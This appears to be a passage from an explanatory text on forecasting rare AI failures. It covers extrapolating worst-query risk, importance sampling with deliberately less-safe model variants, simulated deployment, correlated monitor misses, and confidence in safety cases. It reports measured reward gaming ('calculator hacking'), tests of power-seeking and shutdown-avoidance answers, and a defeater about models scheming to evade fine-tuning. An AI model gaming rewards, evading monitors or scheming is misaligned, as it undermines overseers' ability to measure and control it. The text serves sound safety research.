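In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers and judging each one.

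The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fit. An underestimate is usually the worse mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

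The forecasts improved with more test data. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the bell-curve method.

The effect of an error like this depends on the size of the deployment. If the expected number of failures is 0.001, a tenfold error makes the probability of at least one failure about ten times too high or too low. If the expected number is 100, at least one failure is practically certain either way, and the error changes only the predicted number of failures.

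Jones and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying the instructions that set its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. This result is encouraging, but the usual caution about multiple-choice tests applies.

The method has two main limits. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but people who want to misuse a model will adapt their queries to it. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require generating about that many.

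Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, traced part of the error in these forecasts to noise from using only a few top scores. When those scores are plotted in the usual way, the noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Another part of the error arises because the tail may curve up or down instead of following a straight line.

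The most worrying errors come from rare kinds of prompt. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If nothing in the test resembles those prompts, the line describes only the ordinary ones, and the forecast may be far too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a reply to real user prompts marked as toxic began with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

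Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits it. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. When they left out a safeguard that stopped the training from raising any risk score, the forecasts still improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They trained language models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the remedy would work on the largest models.

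### Measuring rare failures directly

Other recent methods need less computation to measure small probabilities. Angell and colleagues first showed that a single attempt at each request can miss many failures. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

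To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by

(its probability under the real model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

An answer that is 1,000 times less probable under the real model therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights over all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the real model's failure probability. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

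Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model. They blend it with the safe version in different proportions, measure the failure rate of blends that fail often, and extrapolate to the safe version. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that precise estimates for individual queries could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which need elicitation probabilities as input.

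Another approach splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a random prompt will make a model produce an extremely long answer. Its program keeps the prompts with the longest answers, generates similar prompts whose answers are at least as long, and repeats. If it keeps the top 10% at each of three stages, and 20% of the final prompts produce answers that pass the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

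That probability depends on what counts as a random prompt, so the reference class problem arises for prompts as well as models. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from another language model's vocabulary, and the results changed considerably when they used a different model's vocabulary. They warn that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

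OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After the release, they checked the forecasts by running the same grader on the new model's real conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has started using this method before releasing models.

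Across several releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training signal. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the measured rate was 35.2. In a million conversations, that would be 352 cases rather than 17. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product that engineers may be able to reduce.

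For GPT-5.4, a simpler forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. But the simulation gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. This is a good reason to run the simulation, since a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

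Even this method can't detect the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. A slightly rarer kind could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

The calculations so far have treated a single failure rate, or a single list of elicitation probabilities, as known. But M's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or zero, and its developer has only a credence about which is correct.

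Kaplan and Garrick explained the difficulty with a coin. You could ask for the probability of heads on the next toss, or for the share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses. A single number answers the question about one toss. The question about 10,000 tosses needs a whole curve, showing how much credence you give to each possible share. They called this the *probability of frequency*. If the curve is p(φ), where φ is the share of heads, its mean gives the credence in heads on the next toss:

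P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ.

You can therefore calculate the single number from the curve, but not the other way around. For example, suppose you are certain that one coin is fair, and you know that another has either two heads or two tails but have no idea which. Your credence in heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. But your credence that the next ten tosses will all be heads is about 0.1% for the fair coin and 50% for the trick coin.

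M is much more like the trick coin. Suppose its customers give it 10,000 tasks. The developer can calculate the expected number of failures from the average rate of 1 in 44,000, or from the two possibilities separately:

0.023 × 10 + 0.977 × 0 = 0.23.

Either way, she should expect 0.23 failures. There is a 97.7% probability that M is sound and will never fail. If it is faulty, it will almost certainly fail at least once, and about 10 times on average. The probability of at least one failure is therefore 2.3%. If she treats the tasks as independent, each with a 1 in 44,000 probability of failure, she will calculate that probability as 1 − e^(−0.23), or about 20%, which is nine times the correct figure.

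The error grows with the number of tasks:

| Tasks | Probability of a failure, treating tasks as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 100 | 0.23% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 2.3% |

The two methods give the same probability for one task and almost the same for 100 tasks. As the number of tasks grows, the correct probability levels off at the credence that M is faulty, while the other method's probability rises towards 100%.

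This is because the tasks are independent only if you already know whether M is faulty. Otherwise, each result is evidence about the others. Before release, the developer gives any particular task a 1 in 44,000 chance of failure. After one failure, she knows that M is faulty and raises the chance for the next task to 1 in 1,000.

The same thing happens when the rate could take any value. The earlier Beta(1, 99) distribution has a mean of 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the probability of at least one failure in the next 100 tasks would be 63%, but averaged over the whole distribution it is about 50%. The function 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ rises more and more slowly as p increases, so its average over several possible rates is lower than its value at the average rate. Using the mean of an uncertain rate therefore overstates the probability of at least one failure, except for a single task, where it is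 exact.

This affects how useful it is to monitor M after release. Suppose the developer can detect any failure and will withdraw M after the first one. The expected number of failures then equals the probability of at least one failure. Calculated correctly, the expected number falls from 0.23 to 0.023, or by 90%. If she had treated the tasks as independent, she would have expected it to fall only to 0.20, and might have concluded that monitoring was hardly worthwhile.

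### Risk curves

The independent calculation overstates the probability of at least one failure but badly understates the probability of many. Kaplan and Garrick's *risk curve* shows both probabilities. They defined a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its damage. If you order the scenarios by damage and add up the likelihoods from the worst one down, you get the curve, which gives the probability of damage at or above each level.

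For M, let the damage be the number of failures in 10,000 tasks:

| At least | Treating tasks as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 20% | 2.3% |
| 5 failures | 0.0004% | 2.2% |
| 10 failures | Less than 1 in a trillion | 1.2% |

Both columns have the same mean, 0.23 failures. If a single failure would be a disaster, assuming independence makes M look about nine times as dangerous as it is. If the company could cope with a few failures but not with ten, the same assumption makes M look perfectly safe.

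For a similar reason, Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, under which a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance are equal if their products match. They also thought one curve was not enough, because analysts are usually unsure how often each scenario would occur. They recommended drawing a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence. An analyst could be, say, 90% confident that damage of a certain size would occur no more than once in 1,000 years.

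M's family has only two curves. The developer gives 97.7% credence to the curve for a sound model, which is zero everywhere, and 2.3% to the curve for a faulty one, which centres on 10 failures. The correct column in the table is their weighted average. The average alone does not show that a better audit could replace it with one of two very different curves.

### Copies and families of models

Running more copies of M does not change these results. The copies have the same weights, so they are all faulty or all sound. If 1,000 copies each carry out 10 tasks, the probability of at least one failure is still 2.3%. It could be slightly lower if many copies receive the same task, since a faulty model may tend to fail on the same inputs each time.

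Different models may or may not share a fault, as with the ten companies and Carlsmith's 25%. Suppose a company uses five models, has a 10% credence that each is faulty, and relies on at least one being sound. If the fault can come only from something the models share, such as one batch of training data, the probability that all five are faulty is 10%. If the faults arise independently, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

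An intermediate assumption is that the models come from a class whose share of faulty members is uncertain. With a Beta(1, 9) distribution for that share, the probability that all five are faulty is

(1/10) × (2/11) × (3/12) × (4/13) × (5/14) ≈ 0.05%,

because each faulty model raises the probability that the next one is faulty too.

| Relation between the faults | At least one model faulty | All five faulty |
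|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% |
| Uncertain share, Beta(1, 9) | 36% | 0.05% |
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |

The expected number of faulty models is 0.5 in every row. The probability of at least one faulty model varies by a factor of about four, but the probability that all five are faulty varies by a factor of 10,000.

If the company doesn't know which row is right, it can average them, and the fully shared case will dominate the average. With a credence of 10% that the fault is shared and 90% that faults are independent, the probability that all five models are faulty is about 1%, which is 1,000 times the independent figure. A company that wants to treat five models as five separate safeguards therefore needs strong evidence that they don't share a source of faults. Buying them from different suppliers may help, though less if the suppliers use similar data and methods.

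### The state-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear engineers ran into this problem when they calculated how often backup equipment would fail. A reactor may have two identical valves in parallel, and the system fails only if neither opens. If each valve fails with probability X, and the failures are independent once X is known, the system fails with probability X². But engineers have only an uncertain estimate of X, based on pooled records for valves of that type.

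The tempting shortcut is to square the mean, E[X]². The correct answer is the mean of the square:

E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X),

where Var(X) is the variance, a measure of how uncertain X is. The correct answer is larger whenever there is any uncertainty. If valves of this type are worse than engineers think, both valves are worse. George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan described the effect in 1981, and engineers call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. The valves need no physical connection. They are correlated only because the engineers' estimates for both would be wrong in the same direction.

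The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains the correction in its 2009 *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (probabilistic risk assessments). In one example, each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015. Squaring that mean gives about 2.3 in a million, but the mean of the square is 6 in a million. Squaring the mean therefore underestimates the system's failure probability by a factor of about 2.7 and the variance of the result by a factor of about 50. The error can also affect which accidents engineers study, because their software often discards combinations of failures that look too improbable to matter.

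For n identical components that must all fail, the ratio of the correct answer to the shortcut is

R = E[Xⁿ] / E[X]ⁿ.

Analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of X follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For that distribution, E[Xⁿ] = exp(nμ + n²σ²/2), while E[X]ⁿ = exp(nμ + nσ²/2). Dividing one by the other leaves

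R = exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2).

The typical failure rate μ cancels, so the result depends only on the number of components and the uncertainty σ. Engineers usually state the uncertainty as an *error factor*, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, which equals exp(1.645σ). An error factor of 10 means that the true rate has about a 5% chance of being more than ten times the median.

| Components that must all fail | Error factor 5 | Error factor 10 |
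|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 18 | 357 |

The larger ratios depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, compared the lognormal with another common choice, the gamma distribution, after matching their means and variances. For two components the ratios are the same, because only the mean and variance matter. For three components at an error factor of 10, the ratio is about 94 with the gamma and 357 with the lognormal. Few engineers have enough data to tell which shape is right. The ratio also has an upper limit, because a probability can't exceed 1. The five models with a fully shared fault reach that limit, which is 10% divided by 0.001%, or 10,000.

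AI developers face a similar calculation when they use several models to check another model's work. Suppose two monitors of the same type each miss a dangerous action with a mean probability of 1%, and the error factor is 10. Multiplying the means gives an estimate that both monitors miss 1 dangerous action in 10,000. With the correction, the figure is about 7 in 10,000. Even that is probably too low, because it assumes that which actions one monitor misses is unrelated to which actions the other misses. Two similar models are likely to find the same actions hard to recognise, and the correction accounts only for uncertainty about their average miss rate.

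### From one year to a century

People often extend an annual probability of catastrophe to a century with the formula for independent trials. At 1% a year, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The calculation is correct if the annual chance is known to be 1%, but a 1% credence may be an average over very different possibilities.

Suppose you think it equally likely that the annual chance is 0 and that it is 2%. Your credence in a catastrophe next year is 1%. Over a century it is

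0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = 43%.

The difference arises because each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the safer possibility. After 50 such years, your credence in the 2% chance would fall from 50% to about 27%, and your credence in a catastrophe the following year would be about 0.5%. The formula for independent trials keeps it at 1% no matter how many safe years have passed.

*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises forecasts of nuclear war for this mistake. It uses a deliberately high annual estimate of 5% to make the difference clear. If the years are independent, the chance of avoiding war for a century is only 0.6%. In a model that treats the years as exchangeable, and so lowers the estimate after each peaceful year, the chance is 17%. A Beta(1, 19) distribution, with a mean of 5%, gives a similar 16%. After 40 years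 without a war, that distribution would put the next year's risk at 1 in 60, or 1.7%. With more realistic inputs, the post's two models put the probability of war within a century at 76% and 57%.

The same mistake can occur when converting a long-term risk to an annual one. The formula for independent trials converts a 43% risk over a century to about 0.57% a year, but the correct figure for the first year in the example above is 1%. Converting a long-term forecast correctly requires knowing what range of annual chances the forecaster had in mind, which forecasters rarely publish.

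An exchangeable model is not always suitable either. One commenter on the post notes that the underlying risk changes over very long periods, so early years are weaker evidence about later ones. Another distinguishes a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from a *step risk*, which comes with a particular transition. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, with AI as the largest source. The second commenter treats the AI part as a step risk. If so, the one-in-six estimate would not carry over to every later century, because the transition happens only once.

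### Which event the probability describes

All these calculations depend on whether the event is a failure on one task, in one deployment or in one year. Regulators also have to choose the event. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a system's obligations under the Act depend on how risky it is. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act does not settle which event the probability should describe.

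They compare this with a 40% chance of rain. If the forecaster means that it rained on 40% of similar days, there is a good chance of a dry day. If she means that it will rain for 40% of the day, some rain is almost certain.

For an AI system the gap can be much larger. Take an invented system with a million users, each of whom has 100 interactions a year, and a known one-in-a-million probability of harm in each interaction:

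| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One interaction causes harm | 0.0001% |
| One user suffers harm during a year | 0.01% |
| Someone suffers harm during a year | Practically 100% |

All three rows describe the same system, which causes about 100 harms a year. If a regulator treated any probability below 0.1% as low without specifying which event it referred to, the provider could get a low-risk rating by reporting either of the first two figures. The same system would be rated high-risk if the provider reported the third.

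The Act does not set such a numerical threshold, and it classifies many systems by their use rather than by a calculated probability. But providers will still have some discretion, because Article 6(3) allows them to argue that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses poses no significant risk in practice, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate risks and keep them acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could do "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation gives the lowest figure. A company could also collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero, although by the rule of three, so little data could not rule out a substantial risk.

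Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. They also argue that regulators should consider severity before probability. Like Kaplan and Garrick, they worry that multiplying the two could make an extreme but improbable harm look minor. Under their approach, a company could not avoid scrutiny of a very severe harm by choosing to report a tiny probability per interaction.

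Asking for an annual figure would not be enough, because it can be calculated wrongly. If M carries out a million tasks a year and its provider reports a failure probability of 1 in 44,000 per task, a regulator who treats the tasks as independent will conclude that at least one failure a year is practically certain. The correct probability is 2.3%, but if M is faulty, it will fail about 1,000 times that year. The regulator needs both numbers, and can't work out either from the per-task probability alone.

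## Allowing for error in the safety argument

The figures for M all depend on assumptions, such as that the audit catches 80% of faulty models. Before releasing M, its developer may have to convince her managers or a regulator that these assumptions hold. She could do this with a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write safety cases, and AI companies have begun to.

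Suppose her safety case concludes that the probability of a disaster in M's first year is one in a million. That figure applies only if the argument is sound, so her managers also need a credence that it is sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this credence to a weather forecaster's record. If 19 of every 20 days turn out sunny when the forecaster predicts sun, you can be 95% confident in the next forecast of sun. The 95% is a class frequency, where the class is the forecaster's predictions of sun. Frontier AI is too new for its safety cases to have a record like that.

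### Adding the two possibilities

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to combine the two quantities. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound, so that its theory and its model of the situation are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

The safety case supplies only P(X | A), which here is one in a million. Suppose the managers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 100 probability of disaster. The total is

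0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer made M twice as safe according to her own argument, the total would fall only to 10.5 in a million. If she halved the chance of a flaw, it would fall to 6.

The correction matters much less when the original figure is high. After M passed its audit, the developer's credence that it was faulty fell to 2.3%. If she has a 5% credence that the audit revealed nothing about M, in which case she should return to the 10% base rate, her overall credence that M is faulty rises only to about 2.7%.

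If the argument for a one-in-a-million risk contains an error, the risk is probably higher, because almost any alternative to that estimate is higher. If the estimate were 50%, an error could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.

### Are the other inputs just guesses?

The managers made up the 1 in 1,000 and the 1 in 100, and the answer depends heavily on both. With one in a million in the safety case, the totals per million are:

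| Chance that the argument is flawed | 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if flawed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments are flawed, starting with retractions in biomedical journals. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000 papers, but according to a statistical model it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of error is probably higher. For simple slips in arithmetic, they looked at hospital dosing errors, which occurred in 1–2% of drug administrations even though lives were at stake.

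Applying these figures to a safety case is direct inference from a rather remote class, because a safety case for an AI model is not much like a biomedical paper and the people who write it usually want a particular answer. Physics offers closer examples. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, an influential analysis put the risk that it would create a destructive form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The safety argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but any observers would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous the laws of physics were. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and arrived at an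 even lower risk.

That example also shows why a high chance of a flaw does not by itself make an estimate useless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) compares the estimated probability of disaster directly with the chance that the estimate is wrong, but the risk added by a possible flaw is the product of P(not-A) and P(X | not-A). If a flawed argument would leave only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a 0.3% chance of a flaw adds 3 in a billion, which is about the size of the original estimate. When the estimate is extremely small, however, this product makes up almost all of the risk. The same paper reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, but nobody can be nearly that sure of an argument.

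P(X | not-A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is usually the hardest number to estimate. A flaw mostly leaves us with the estimate we would have made without the argument, so it doesn't make disaster likely. For an AI model, that estimate may be a class frequency, but a new kind of experiment has no such class.

Ord and colleagues dealt with this by working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. A disaster at the Large Hadron Collider that destroyed the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of a serious flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the probability of disaster given a flaw has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below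 0.15%. They thought nobody could defend a number that low without a further argument. This is probably the best answer to the objection that such probabilities are guesses, since people can judge whether a required value is believable without agreeing on the true one.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a more general answer. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and people often have to make choices based only on contested expert judgement. This is a good reason to use rough numbers, but not to report the total as though it were precise. "Somewhere between 2 and 100 in a million" would be a more honest conclusion from the table than "11 in a million".

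A second argument can reduce the risk of error. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, each later one needed only if those before it fail. Any black holes the collider made should decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, as a dangerous black hole would have to. If they lasted and could lose their charge, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

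In the example of M, a second argument that was equally reliable and fully independent would cut the total risk from 11 to about 1.01 in a million. If we instead have a 10% credence that any flaw in one argument is also in the other, the total is about 2 in a million. The second argument still removes most of the risk, but a possible shared flaw raises the risk from error from 0.01 to about 1 in a million.

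### Software that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) combined similar quantities for software in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They considered a system with two programs, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Program A is complex and sometimes fails. Program B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be *perfect*, meaning it will never fail in use.

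The system fails only when both programs fail on the same demand, an occasion when they have to act. Multiplying their failure rates could give far too low an answer, because the demands that are hard for one program may also be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiplied A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

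This works because whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If you already know both probabilities, learning that A has failed on a particular demand doesn't change the probability that B is perfect. The result is an upper limit because it assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

Suppose M is faulty and attempts something harmful on 1 task in 1,000, and a small checking program is supposed to block these attempts. If the developer has a 1% credence that the checker is imperfect, the probability of harm on any one task is at most 1 in 100,000. This limit is a failure rate over tasks multiplied by a credence about a single program. Every task relies on that program, so the tasks are not independent, as was also true when M itself might be faulty. Over a million tasks, the expected number of harmful actions is at most 10, but the probability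 of any harm is still no more than 1%. If the checker is imperfect, there could be about 1,000 harmful actions.

The multiplication assumes that both numbers are known. In practice, an assessor is unsure of them, and the same mistake could make both too optimistic. For example, the people who built M and the checker may have misunderstood in the same way which actions are harmful. Littlewood and Rushby showed that an assessor can allow for this by setting aside a probability C for such a shared mistake and assuming that the system then always fails. The limit becomes

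C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If C is 1 in 10,000, the limit for M rises from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000, and the shared mistake accounts for nearly all of the new limit.

The method is useful only if the claim of perfection is credible. That claim isn't credible for a large language model, but it may be for a short program that enforces a fixed rule, such as never allowing the model to delete a backup.

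### A safety case with seven parts

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify how much confidence a safety case deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method that Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, to part of a template for arguing that a model cannot give hackers dangerous help. The safety team first builds an argument whose steps are logically valid. It then looks for *defeaters*, reasons to doubt some part of the argument, and tries to resolve them. Finally, it judges whether any remaining doubts are acceptable, and the argument is assigned a probability only if they are.

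The part they studied was meant to show that if a new type of cyberattack appeared, the company would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. It rested on three claims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day once its main safety claim is no longer true.

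Four supporting claims complete the argument. One is that the three steps follow each other without delay, and the other three each connect a step to its evidence. For instance, a successful test of the emergency procedure counts as evidence only if the test resembles real conditions. One defeater was evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure.

If all seven claims have to be true and are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. For 95% confidence overall, each claim needs a probability of about 99.3% if all are equally probable (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). This is a demanding standard for a claim such as "monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day". With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, and some doubt about the supporting ones, the overall confidence came to about 20%.

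A complete safety case has many more parts. If it had ten sections like this one, each with seven claims and 99.3% confidence in each claim, the overall confidence would be only about 60%.

Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts. If each claim has a 0.7% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 7 × 0.7%, or about 5%. They describe this method as relying on independence too, but the limit holds however the claims are related. The effect of different relationships is easy to calculate:

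| Relation between the seven claims | Overall confidence if each is 95% probable | Probability each needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can be false | 65% | 99.3% |
| Independent | 70% | 99.3% |
| All true or all false together | 95% | 95% |

The requirement is therefore between 95% and 99.3%. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the three steps may depend on the same budget and team, so the claims are likely to be true or false together to some extent. A shared cause helps here because the argument needs every claim to be true, but it hurts when only one of several safeguards has to work.

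The structure of the argument matters more. Suppose the company had two independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with seven parts, and either would be enough. To be 95% confident overall, the company would need only about 78% confidence in each argument, which means about 96.4% in each part. That allows about five times as much doubt in each part as a single seven-part argument would. Barrett and colleagues suggest looking into alternative structures like this one.

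The calculation is also pessimistic because it treats the conclusion as false whenever any part is false. If monitoring took two days, the company could still meet the seven-day limit by revising the safety case in four. The 95% is P(A), the credence that the argument is sound. If the conclusion had a 50% chance of being true when some part was false, the credence in it would be 97.5%. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a system is safe as a function of the probability of the safety claim and the confidence in the argument, but they don't specify the function. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* can serve as that function, though it needs a third input, the probability of harm if the argument is unsound.

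A developer has some choice over how to divide her uncertainty between the claim and her confidence in the argument for it. She could claim that M poses no cyber risk and have low confidence in the argument, or claim only that the probability of serious damage is below some limit and have higher confidence. Readers need to see both the claim and the confidence to compare the two options.

### Asking language models for the probabilities

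The seven probabilities must be estimated, and often they are forecasts of what people will do. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the estimates were close enough together.

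The panel was first tested on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters on these questions, but its forecasts were less extreme. Dawid's example of the forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain showed that good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative.

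The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would turn out to be justified. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%, including those for serious attacks staying undisclosed and developers having incentives not to shut a model down. The eighth, for models scheming to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the template to resolve or weaken most of these doubts, but the estimates are far above the roughly 0.7% doubt that a claim needing 99.3% confidence can tolerate.

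When they repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They saw this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements are hard to reproduce. But it is weak evidence of accuracy, because fifty instances of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, whatever roles they play.

Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the probabilities mainly to compare arguments or to find the weakest parts of one, which seems right for now. The 99.3% figure is useful because it shows how little room for doubt there is in a long chain of claims, even if nobody can tell whether a particular claim deserves 99% or 90%.

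### What developers publish

The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. They don't extend to deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

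OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which covers training and deployment, describes several layers of protection and two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by employees and one before its release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. This single judgement doesn't separate the probability that the protections would fail from OpenAI's confidence in its own reasoning. The post reports that OpenAI revised its reasoning after a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, concluding that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

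Anthropic publishes its risk ratings in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low.

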